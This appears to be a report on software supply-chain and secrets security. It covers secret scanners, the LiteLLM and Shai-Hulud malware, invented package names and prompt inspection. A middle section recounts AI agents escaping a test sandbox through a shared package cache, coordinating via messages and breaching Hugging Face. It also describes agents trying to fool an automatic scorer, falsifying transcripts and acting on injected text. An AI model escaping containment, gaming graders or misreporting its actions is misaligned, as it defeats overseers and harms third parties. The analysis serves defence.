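Many services issue keys in a recognisable format. A key for the email service SendGrid, for example, begins with "SG." followed by groups of 22 and 43 characters. A secret scanner compares every line of code with a list of these formats, written as regular expressions (formulas that describe a set of strings). Scanners tend to miss keys from new companies because nobody has written a regular expression for them yet. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual count by a company that sells secret scanning, gives the example of DeepSeek, whose keys it found 113,000 times in 2025.

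A scanner can also miss a secret in a familiar format because of the characters at its edges. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys from the scanners' rules and placed them in different kinds of source code. Mishra's own scanner caught at least 99.8% of the keys in ten settings but only 52% of those that ended in a hyphen. Some of its rules marked the end of a key where letters and digits give way to punctuation, which is the wrong place if the key itself ends in punctuation. Two rules missed such keys entirely, and three reported a shortened version. A provider would reject the shortened key, so a leaked key that still works could be mistaken for a harmless one.

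Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, had a different fault. For six of the nine key types it detected, it recognised a key only if the character after it was on a fixed list. Such faults are easy to introduce and hard to notice. Mishra's first attempt to repair the hyphen problem made two rules fail on a case they had previously handled, and only a rerun of the whole test revealed this.

Passwords and many internal keys have no fixed format, so scanners also look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, the average unpredictability of each character in bits:

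*H* = −Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the string made up of character *i*. In "testtest", half the characters are t, a quarter are e and a quarter are s, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The string "q7Xv2LmT" has eight different characters, each with a share of one eighth, so its entropy is 8 × 0.125 × 3 = 3 bits. A scanner with a threshold of 2.5 bits would flag only the second string.

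It would also flag the word "password", which has 2.75 bits of entropy per character. No eight-character string can score above 3, so a word and a random key of that length can have similar scores, and the test works better on longer strings. Even a long string may be harmless, because the hashes that developers use to pin files look as random as keys, and a large project can contain thousands of them.

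Scanners therefore check the surrounding text. A random string after "db_password =" is probably a secret, while the same string after "checksum =" probably isn't. This helps less when the secret appears in ordinary prose. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code for AI agents, and finds keys written into plain-language instructions or printed while a program runs. Existing detectors do not cover either case.

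A scanner can check whether a key still works by sending a harmless request to the service that issued it. If the service accepts the key, the leak is real and somebody should deal with it quickly. The lack of a result doesn't show that a key is harmless, because many passwords and keys belong to internal systems that an outside scanner can't reach. GitGuardian counts 1.3 million secrets that it cannot check this way, and rates about 17,000 of them as critical. It estimates that a team that deals only with confirmed keys would miss 46% of the critical ones. Some working keys matter little, such as those for a test system with no real data.

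Scanners' accuracy varies widely in independent tests. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) compared nine scanners, and five had a precision below 7%. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, 75%, but a recall of only 6%. Its F1 score of 48% implies a recall of about 35% on the study's second measure of recall. Gitleaks had a precision of 46%, and its F1 score of 60% implies a recall of about 86%.

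Secret scanners have changed since 2023, and newer results do not establish which is best. Mishra compared three scanners on ten types of key and found no statistically significant difference in recall. The scanners' ranking for false alarms on artificial examples was reversed on 292,527 lines of real code.

### Why deleting a secret is not enough

Git keeps every saved version of a project. If a developer commits (saves) a key on Monday and deletes it on Tuesday, anyone with a copy of the repository can still find it in Monday's version. A scanner therefore has to read the whole history once, and after that only the new commits.

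Developers can rewrite the history to remove the key, but this changes the identifier of every later commit and leaves the key in any copies that other people have already made. The insurance company should first revoke the key by telling the service to stop accepting it. The company can then issue a replacement, check the service's logs for unfamiliar activity, and rewrite the history if it still wants to.

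Closing access to exposed files does not disable the keys in them. GitGuardian found thousands of code servers and container registries that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. About 18% of the registries closed within weeks, but some of the keys found in them still worked.

Stopping a key before it enters the history is much easier than removing it later. A scanner on the developer's machine can check each commit, and GitHub's Push Protection can block an upload that contains a recognised key. Both depend on the same detection rules, so an unusual password can still get through.

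### How many secrets leak

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Commits grew faster, by 43% to 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per 1,000 commits fell slightly, from about 16 to 15.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that GitGuardian's figures are a vendor's measurement rather than a census, because the total depends on what the company's detectors recognise and how it handles duplicates. For example, GitGuardian originally reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024, but after it rescanned its old data with a better filter for false alarms, its new growth rate implies about 21 million.

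Academic measurements are older or narrower than GitGuardian's. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier study that monitored GitHub for six months, analysed more than 100,000 repositories and found that secrets leaked continually. The earlier study supports GitGuardian's general finding but cannot confirm the 2025 total.

Secrets appear to be more common in private code than in public code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, and suggests that developers take less care when they expect only colleagues to read their code. It also found that 28% of the incidents it recorded happened entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where repository scans would miss them.

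Keys for AI services accounted for 1,275,105 of the public leaks in 2025, up 81% from the year before. GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, and confirmed that 2,117 worked. Some popular setup guides tell developers to put a key directly in the configuration file, which they may then upload with the rest of the project.

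It is less clear whether code written with AI leaks more secrets. GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits listing Claude Code as a co-author contained a secret, against 1.5% of all public commits. Its monthly figures contradict that average, peaking at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and falling to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by humans alone. The 3.2% yearly average cannot be higher than the highest month, and should be well below it, because December's low rate applied to 2.16 million commits.

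From April, Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as other commits, so each had more room for a key. The monthly data suggest that commits made with Claude Code leaked more secrets in mid-2025 but no longer did by the end of the year. Nobody appears to have published an academic comparison. GitGuardian identifies AI-written code by a label in the commit, so it would count the code as human-written if the developer had removed the label.

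### Finding dangerous packages

A project may name ten packages and install hundreds, because packages depend on other packages. A dependency scanner starts from the full list of these packages, preferably in a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of each one. It looks up every name and version in a database of known problems. A typical record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), identifies a malicious release by its package name and the registry that distributed it, PyPI, which is the main public registry for Python.

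This method is inexpensive and accurate for problems that somebody has already reported. It cannot find a new malicious package, and a match does not show that the program ever uses the faulty code.

Other scanners look for suspicious behaviour in packages, such as running code during installation, reading password files or contacting an unfamiliar address. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) examined 11 such tools for npm, the JavaScript registry. It puts the precision of existing tools at 50% to 99% and their recall at 44% to 99%. Tools based on machine learning also became less accurate over time, so a good result from last year may no longer hold.

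In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), researchers ran a detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, so about 55% of the packages it flagged were malicious. The researchers had set it to flag only about 0.1% of harmless packages.

A large software company tested the same detector on the 1,596 packages it used. Because it had so few packages to check, it could use a much more sensitive setting, with a target false-positive rate of 10%, and still get only 1.24 false alarms a day. The insurance company could do the same.

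### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. People and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that stole passwords and keys.

The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a compromised vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build pipeline. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing token exposed through Trivy. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers then appear to have bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the files directly to PyPI. The public source code on GitHub contained no sign of the malware, so a review of that code would not have found it.

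The first malicious version ran its malware only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. The second included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even during installation, so it could steal developers' keys even if they never used the package. Both versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that developers use to log in to other machines, and sent them to addresses that resembled those of real companies. On Kubernetes, the second version also tried to read every secret in the cluster and install a backdoor on each machine.

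A bug in the litellm malware led to its discovery. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that an engineer's code editor downloaded version 1.82.8 because another package depended on it. The malicious file started a new Python process, which ran the same file and started another, until the machine crashed. The engineer used Claude Code to investigate, and FutureSearch, which makes AI research tools, reported the package to PyPI. Malware without this bug might have stayed hidden for longer.

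Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available:

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not stated |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

PyPI, which runs the registry, gives figures that are consistent with each other. They imply about 780 malicious downloads a minute, a little under half of LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700. If all 119,000 malicious downloads had happened within 46 minutes, the rate would have been about 2,600 a minute, well above the package's normal rate. A company should check its own records for a still longer period, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, because LiteLLM warns anyone who installed the package between those times.

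Many users were exposed because their software automatically accepted the newest version. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% would have allowed one of the malicious versions. A lock file made before the attack would have kept the malicious versions out. LiteLLM's official Docker image was also safe, because it pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

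PyPI also recommends a dependency cooldown, which makes the installer ignore package versions published in the last few days. A three-day delay would have blocked both malicious versions of LiteLLM. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so companies need a way to make exceptions for them. A cooldown works only if somebody finds the malware during the delay. In this case, a user who had installed the package immediately found it. Security researchers also regularly scan new PyPI uploads.

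According to Datadog Security Labs, the LiteLLM attack was one stage of a longer campaign by a group called TeamPCP. The group had already reached npm and the security company Checkmarx, and three days after LiteLLM it hit telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. Faster handling of reports doesn't shorten the time before someone makes one. Reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine of telnyx, but the malicious release was still available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

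PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to Seth Larson, who works on its security. Without this rule, someone with a stolen publishing token could have added a malicious file to an old version that many companies trusted. Pinning the version number alone might not have protected them, but a lock file with hashes would have rejected the new file.

### The Shai-Hulud worms

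The Shai-Hulud attacks on npm in September and November 2025 spread automatically. When somebody installed an infected package, the malware looked for publishing tokens and used any it found to infect other packages, which could then spread it to other developers.

GitGuardian analysed data that the second worm had stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. About 59% of the machines were build servers, whose keys often give access to software that many people use. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so removing it from one file would usually have left several copies behind.

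### Packages that AI models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. If an attacker registers the invented name, anyone who follows the recommendation will install the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often language models recommend packages that do not exist. They asked 16 models to write Python and JavaScript code, using questions from Stack Overflow and others written by a language model. They then checked the package names in 576,000 code samples against lists of real packages. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers found 205,474 different invented names.

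An attacker needs invented package names that models will produce again. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Code Creates Major Security Risk Through 'Package Hallucinations'* (2025), 43% of the invented names appeared in more than one query, so an attacker could find likely targets by asking a model ordinary programming questions.

All of those models date from 2023 and 2024. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the test in April 2026 on five newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. None of the five beat GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the earlier test, which also scored 3.6%. All five invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several AI companies.

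The newer test is more careful than the old one. Churilov first published rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, then checked every name against the live registries and removed those that were not real errors. Some of the removed names came from correct code in which a package's name differed from the name a program uses to load it. Churilov's results may still not apply to current coding agents, because the tested models could not look up a package before recommending it, as current agents can.

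Open models have only partly caught up with commercial ones. Churilov tested one open model, the large DeepSeek V3.2, and it performed about as well as the commercial models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python. One of the small models invented nearly half of the packages it named. Letting the models retrieve relevant information before answering reduced the average to 11.5%, which is still too high to trust the package names without checking them.

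Attackers do not seem to have exploited this widely yet. Churilov found that somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 invented package names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may have been harmless, since researchers also register names to protect them. But the models suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. A scanner that only checks whether a package exists would approve an invented name as soon as an attacker registered it. The insurance company could instead require a review of any package its developers have not used before.

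### More code than people can review

Reviewers used to be a useful second check for secrets and unfamiliar packages, but they have less time for each change as AI speeds up the writing of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI. It covers 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

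| Measure | Before | April 2026, or end of the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number and reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times in each developer's output to AI, but cannot say how much of the remaining increase it caused.

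The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence about whether changes leaked secrets or added malicious packages. A leaked key or a package that quietly steals passwords does not stop a program from working, so nobody would reverse the change until they discovered the harm.

The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other organisations may see a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations with AI projects and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active people caused much of it.

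Open-source projects often have even less review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted pull requests produced jointly by a person and an AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Organisations that depend on such projects should not assume that a second person has read the code.

Automatic scanners can keep up with this volume, but someone has to decide how to respond to their alerts. A company could require human review for any change that adds a package, alters the build pipeline or touches code that handles passwords, and let automated review cover more of the rest. Reviewers would then spend their limited time on the changes most likely to cause a security problem.

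### From an alert to a revoked key

Finding a leaked key does little good if nobody revokes it. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% were still valid. A year earlier the figure was nearly 70%, so only about one in twelve of the remaining keys stopped working during 2025. GitGuardian does not report a typical time to revocation, but for most of these keys it is evidently more than three years.

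Owners of leaked secrets often fail to act even when warned. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million automatic alerts to developers in 2025. In a separate project with Google, it sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations about leaked private keys that matched website certificates, and fewer than 10% responded. The certificates remained a risk until the researchers contacted the issuing authorities, which revoked them all.

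Revoking an exposed key is difficult partly because a company may have copied it into several programs and build systems. Revoking it before replacing every copy could shut down a service that customers rely on. Teams with a long list of alerts therefore tend to postpone the awkward ones, which may be the most dangerous.

AI can help to shorten the list of possible secrets. GitGuardian uses machine learning to remove strings that only look like secrets and to rank the rest by risk, using details such as the type of key and where it appeared. It reports a precision of about 99% in internal tests. GitGuardian accepts a small risk that the filter will discard real secrets in doubtful cases, but it gives no recall figure, so customers cannot tell how many are discarded.

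Language models can also help investigate attacks. FutureSearch published the conversation that the engineer, who had no training in security research, had with Claude Code during the LiteLLM attack. The conversation began with a frozen laptop and ended with a public warning. One success does not show how often a model would dismiss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and no study cited here measures either rate for triage in a working security team.

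Revoking keys is easier to automate when a company keeps them in a central store and its programs fetch them from there. The security team can then replace a key in one place, without searching every repository for copies. Keys that expire within minutes or hours reduce the risk further, because a thief has little time to use them.

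## Protecting the platforms where models and code are built

Most of the machines that the second Shai-Hulud worm stole from were build servers. Besides holding valuable keys, a build server spends its time running code that somebody else wrote. Several other machines behind a repository combine powerful access with untrusted input:

| Machine | Purpose | Untrusted input | Access it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
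| Build server | Tests, packages and publishes software | Proposed changes and the packages they install | Private code, publishing tokens, cloud accounts |
| Package cache | Keeps local copies of public packages | Packages, and requests from every build | Public registries, private packages |
| Dataset processor | Reads uploaded datasets to create previews | Files and settings from any uploader | Private datasets, storage, databases |
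| Notebook server | Lets data scientists run code a few lines at a time | Copied code and downloaded models | Any company data its users can open |
| Model hub | Stores and distributes models and datasets | Uploads from strangers | Private files of every account |

These machines need some of this access to do their work. A build server has to fetch private code and publish the result, and a dataset processor has to open private uploads. A package cache is often a safety measure, because it lets machines without an internet connection install public packages. But anyone who can make the cache fetch something other than a package can use it to reach the internet from inside a closed network.

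### How OpenAI's agents got out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards against hacking. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

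Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents installed packages through Artifactory, JFrog's package cache, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. Until early July, they all shared one login that let them store files in the cache as well as read them.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on a task often looked for another way to get a passing score, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among these 198.

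OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the cache, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents made themselves administrators of the cache. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

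The cache crashed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and removed the shared login from new jobs. It also blocked the flaw that had made the agents administrators and reported that flaw to JFrog. Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt cache came online, agents were on the internet again. They later exploited other flaws in Artifactory that JFrog had not known about.

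JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents the speed of repair as the leading factor in security. Speed matters especially for companies that run Artifactory themselves and have to install each update, whereas JFrog updates its cloud customers directly. The developer Willison (2026) notes that one Artifactory release listed eight numbered vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff. But OpenAI's dates show the limits of fast repair, because a quick fix in early July kept the agents offline for only about two days.

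Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames the incident on the design of the test environment. OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another but let them all reach a single component with network access. This design explains the failure better than any single flaw, because the agents could look for a new flaw in that component each time OpenAI fixed one.

The shared cache also let the agents work together. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the cache (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

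### From one dataset to several clusters

The agents suspected that Hugging Face stored material related to their test. On 9 July, some of them took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base. They did not breach Modal's own systems. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. The tokens let anyone who held them upload files.

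Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview and search them. One flaw in the processing software let a malicious dataset obtain files from the machine it was processed on, including the machine's credentials. Another let a dataset run code there. The agents used the first flaw early on Saturday 11 July and first ran code that afternoon. Within 13 hours of running code on one machine, they had administrator access in several of Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters, the groups of machines that run its services.

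Ordinary configuration mistakes helped them spread. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists three that stand out:

- An account shared between several clusters had full administrator rights because of a setup error.
- A key for signing access tokens was stored where a compromised machine could read it, so the agents could issue valid tokens to themselves.
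- A working key to the company's private network was stored in an environment that ran programs.

The processing software could also obtain the cloud credentials of the machine it ran on, and the agents used these to get further tokens.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of its investigation. The company recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. The total includes preparation on other companies' systems, not only actions inside Hugging Face. It may also be too low, because investigators could count only actions that left a usable record. According to noze, 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, took place on 11 July.

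Most of the agents' actions failed. A human attacker might have given up after a few hundred failures, but hundreds of copies of the agents were working at once and could keep trying. They were also careful in some ways. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said every destructive command the agents sent to a cloud service was a trial run that changed nothing.

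### What the agents accessed

OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset machines and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. The agents took credentials for cloud services, the company's private network and its internal messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The damage to customers was much smaller. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym or from CyberGym, a related security test. They also read some records of searches on the dataset server. They did not alter public models, datasets or applications, and Hugging Face checked that its published packages and container images were clean.

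The two companies' accounts differ on whether the source code was changed. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to build workflows. OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request, which was later closed and its branch deleted without being merged. Both accounts could be accurate if Hugging Face was describing only what remained in its code. OpenAI's account is later and more specific, so it is safer to assume that the agents changed a repository but released nothing.

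The accounts also differ on the agents' goal. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. In either case, the agents targeted Hugging Face for what its users stored there. A company that hosts other people's files can therefore become a target for reasons unrelated to its own business.

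Most evidence about the damage comes from the two companies involved, but outside researchers have since added some details from public traces. For example, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that agents searched the company's Slack messages for information about their test.

### How the companies found out

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with help from a language model that sorts its security signals, when a connection between several of them revealed the attack. However, noze reports that several tools had produced signals during the attack and that nobody had given them a high enough priority. The last recorded action came about 46 hours after the agents first ran code on a Hugging Face machine.

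OpenAI took longer to realise that it was involved. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert showed that agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating, OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to revoke them, but Hugging Face had already revoked two because of the attack. By then it was 20 July, 12 days after the agents had reached the internet.

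### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

Hugging Face wanted to use language models to read the attack logs, which were too long for people to work through quickly. It first tried commercial models over the internet. Forlini identifies these as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

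Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers to help decode data that the agents had compressed and encrypted. The decoding mattered because, according to noze, a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials, some of which might still have worked, to another company.

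Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. A small organisation may not have the hardware to run a large model, but it can check in advance whether its usual provider will analyse attack logs. Hugging Face does not present its experience as a reason to remove safeguards from commercial models.

### What failed and what changed

The companies have since changed most of the safeguards that failed:

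| Company | What failed | What the company changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | All the agents shared a cache that could reach the internet | Removed Artifactory from the research environment |
| OpenAI | Agents gained control of the machines around their sandboxes | Required virtual-machine sandboxes and two independent layers of network controls for risky work |
| OpenAI | Staff let the test continue after an alert | Told staff to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |
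| Hugging Face | Datasets could run code during processing | Closed the faulty code paths |
| Hugging Face | Processing software could obtain its machine's cloud credentials | Blocked that access throughout the cluster |
| Hugging Face | Nobody connected the early signals in time | Arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day |

OpenAI has also expanded its automatic monitoring of the reasoning that models write while they work. It says the current system would have caught the initial activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents were very open in their reasoning, but OpenAI is judging the system on an incident it already understands. Detection is not enough if the people who receive the warning decide to carry on, as they did after the alert in June.

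### Attacks on build systems

On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to open a draft pull request in one of Hugging Face's private repositories. This automatically started the build pipeline, which ran a command that contacted an outside address. If a company checks code only before merging it, the code may therefore have already run on a machine that holds secrets by the time anyone checks it.

Agents also attacked OpenAI's internal software supply. Build and test systems often start from a container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. On 9 July, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to store their own image under the name of a trusted one. Any job that requested the trusted image by name could then have received the agents' version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any job received it. A job that requested the image by its hash would have detected the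 substitution.

On 19 July, agents stole tokens for a build pipeline at OpenAI and used other stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the company's central secret store. A central store makes any account that can read all of it extremely valuable to an attacker. Each program should therefore be able to read only the secrets it uses.

### Coding agents as part of the platform

A coding agent belongs on the list of machines to protect, since it reads text from many places and can run commands with a developer's access. The insurance company's developers may know that they should not run a stranger's program, but they may not realise that a stranger's text can have a similar effect. A coding agent can take in such text from several places:

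- **Project files.** Many coding agents automatically read a file of instructions in the project folder. Anyone who can change that file can influence what the agent does for every developer on the project.
- **Extensions.** An extension for a code editor or an agent may contain both instructions and programs. It often runs with the developer's full permissions, and an automatic update can change it after the company has approved it.
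- **Tool servers.** An agent connected through MCP receives a description of each tool as well as its results, and either can contain misleading instructions. The server may also hold keys to the services behind it.
- **Issue text.** On a public project, anyone can report a problem. If a developer asks an agent to fix the problem, the agent reads the stranger's report.

The model receives information and instructions together as text and can't reliably tell them apart. Poisoned chat templates exploit the same weakness from inside the model file.

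The July incident offers some evidence of how readily agents act on text they find. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board in the cache during the main part of the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Agents recognised that this was outside their task and unethical, but did it to help the others. These agents lacked the safeguards of a commercial product, and many were stuck on impossible tasks, so the figure does not show how often an ordinary coding agent would obey a malicious issue.

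OpenAI repeated the tests with the system instructions and surrounding software that it uses for Codex, its commercial coding agent. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI also tested Codex's auto-review mode, in which another model checks any action that needs extra permissions and can block it or ask the user. This mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

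These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own tests of agents that misbehaved without a human attacker. An attacker who writes a malicious issue can reword it until the agent or its reviewer accepts it. Auto-review also interrupts developers to ask for confirmation, and a developer who sees many harmless requests may start approving them without reading them.

Human and automatic reviewers also need an accurate record of what the agent did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they checked, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. A company can avoid relying on either finding by recording commands on a system the agent cannot change.

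The insurance company could treat changes to agents' instruction files like changes to code, and allow only extensions and tool servers it has reviewed. It could let an agent that reads public issues propose changes, but not access secrets or publish.

### Four controls and their costs

**Short-lived credentials** would have helped most on 10 July, when agents found the 14 user tokens in a public dataset. Tokens that expired within an hour of being issued would probably have been useless by then. Short lifetimes would have done less to stop the agents once they were inside, because the agents used temporary cloud credentials immediately and could create new tokens with the stolen signing key. A company therefore also needs to keep signing keys in a separate service that signs requests without revealing the key.

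This control requires developers to log in more often. Long jobs can fail if a token expires before they finish, and an outage of the service that issues tokens can stop everyone's work.

**Isolated builds** run each job in a new virtual machine and delete it afterwards. If Hugging Face had processed each dataset this way, with access to only that dataset, the intrusion would probably have ended on the first machine. The malicious datasets could still have run code there, but that code would have had no credentials for the rest of the cluster. Running the draft pull request in an isolated build without access to secrets would also have made it less dangerous.

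New machines take time to start, and jobs run more slowly if they cannot reuse packages from earlier ones. Some tests need a password, so developers have to wait for a review before those tests can run. A failed job is also harder to investigate after its machine has gone. Virtual machines are not a complete defence. On 9 July, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls then blocked one of the agents from reaching the internet until it found a way through Artifactory.

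**Restricting outgoing traffic** could have stopped the attack at the earliest point. OpenAI had restricted its agents' traffic but had not adequately restricted where the cache could connect on their behalf. A separate firewall that allowed the cache to reach only approved package registries would have blocked the first outside connection on 8 July. The approved list would have had to exclude Hugging Face, or the agents might still have reached it through the cache.

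At Hugging Face, the same control would have blocked access to the public file-sharing and message-capture sites that the agents used to send commands and collect results. It would not have stopped them from using public Hugging Face datasets for the same purpose unless the processing machines also lacked permission to write to those datasets.

This control probably causes developers the most inconvenience. After the incident, OpenAI first blocked all outgoing traffic from its research jobs, then removed their package cache. It now allows live internet access only case by case. The insurance company could use a milder version, because a claims assistant needs a fairly stable set of packages. Developers would have to request anything new, and an urgent job might fail because nobody had approved an address it needed.

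**Separate approval for releases** means a second person has to approve each new version, using a login that the build server does not hold. This would have mattered in the July attack if the agents had tried to use their access to the source code to publish a malicious version, but they released nothing, so it would not have stopped any step they completed. To stop the draft pull request, Hugging Face would have needed to require approval before the build server ran the change. That rule would also have to cover automated accounts, because noze reports that the agents used one.

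Where a company enforces approval also matters. The LiteLLM attackers seem to have bypassed the build pipeline, so an approval step there would probably not have stopped them, but one that the registry required could have.

The main drawback of requiring a second person's approval is delay, especially when a security fix is ready at night and that person is asleep. Reviewers with too many requests may also approve them without looking closely. A company that releases software once a week would need only one release approval a week, so it could reasonably ask for a careful review.

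## How prompts are inspected

Once the claims assistant is running, most of the text that leaves the insurance company leaves in prompts. Suppose a claims handler sends this one, followed by 40 lines copied from the company's billing program:

> Write to Marta Lindqvist and apologise for charging her card 4012 8888 8888 1881 twice. The bug is in the code below. Don't mention that we're closing the Leeds office in March.

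The card number here is a public test number, but a real one would be just as easy to paste. The prompt also contains a customer's name, source code and a confidential plan. A scanner needs access to the text before it can find any of these.

### Where a scanner can read a prompt

Prompts to online services travel in encrypted form. A device that only watches the network learns which service an employee contacted, but not what they wrote. A company can read the text itself in five places:

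| Place | What it can read | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser extension | Text and files that an employee adds to a web page | Desktop apps, coding agents and browsers without the extension |
| Software on the device | Files, copied text and running programs, including local models | Personal phones and computers |
| Network proxy that decrypts traffic | Most prompts and replies from company devices | Local models, personal devices and programs that reject the proxy |
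| Gateway in front of a model | Complete requests and replies, including retrieved documents | Anything sent by another route |
| Provider's audit interface | Conversations in the company's own account, from any device | Personal accounts and other providers |

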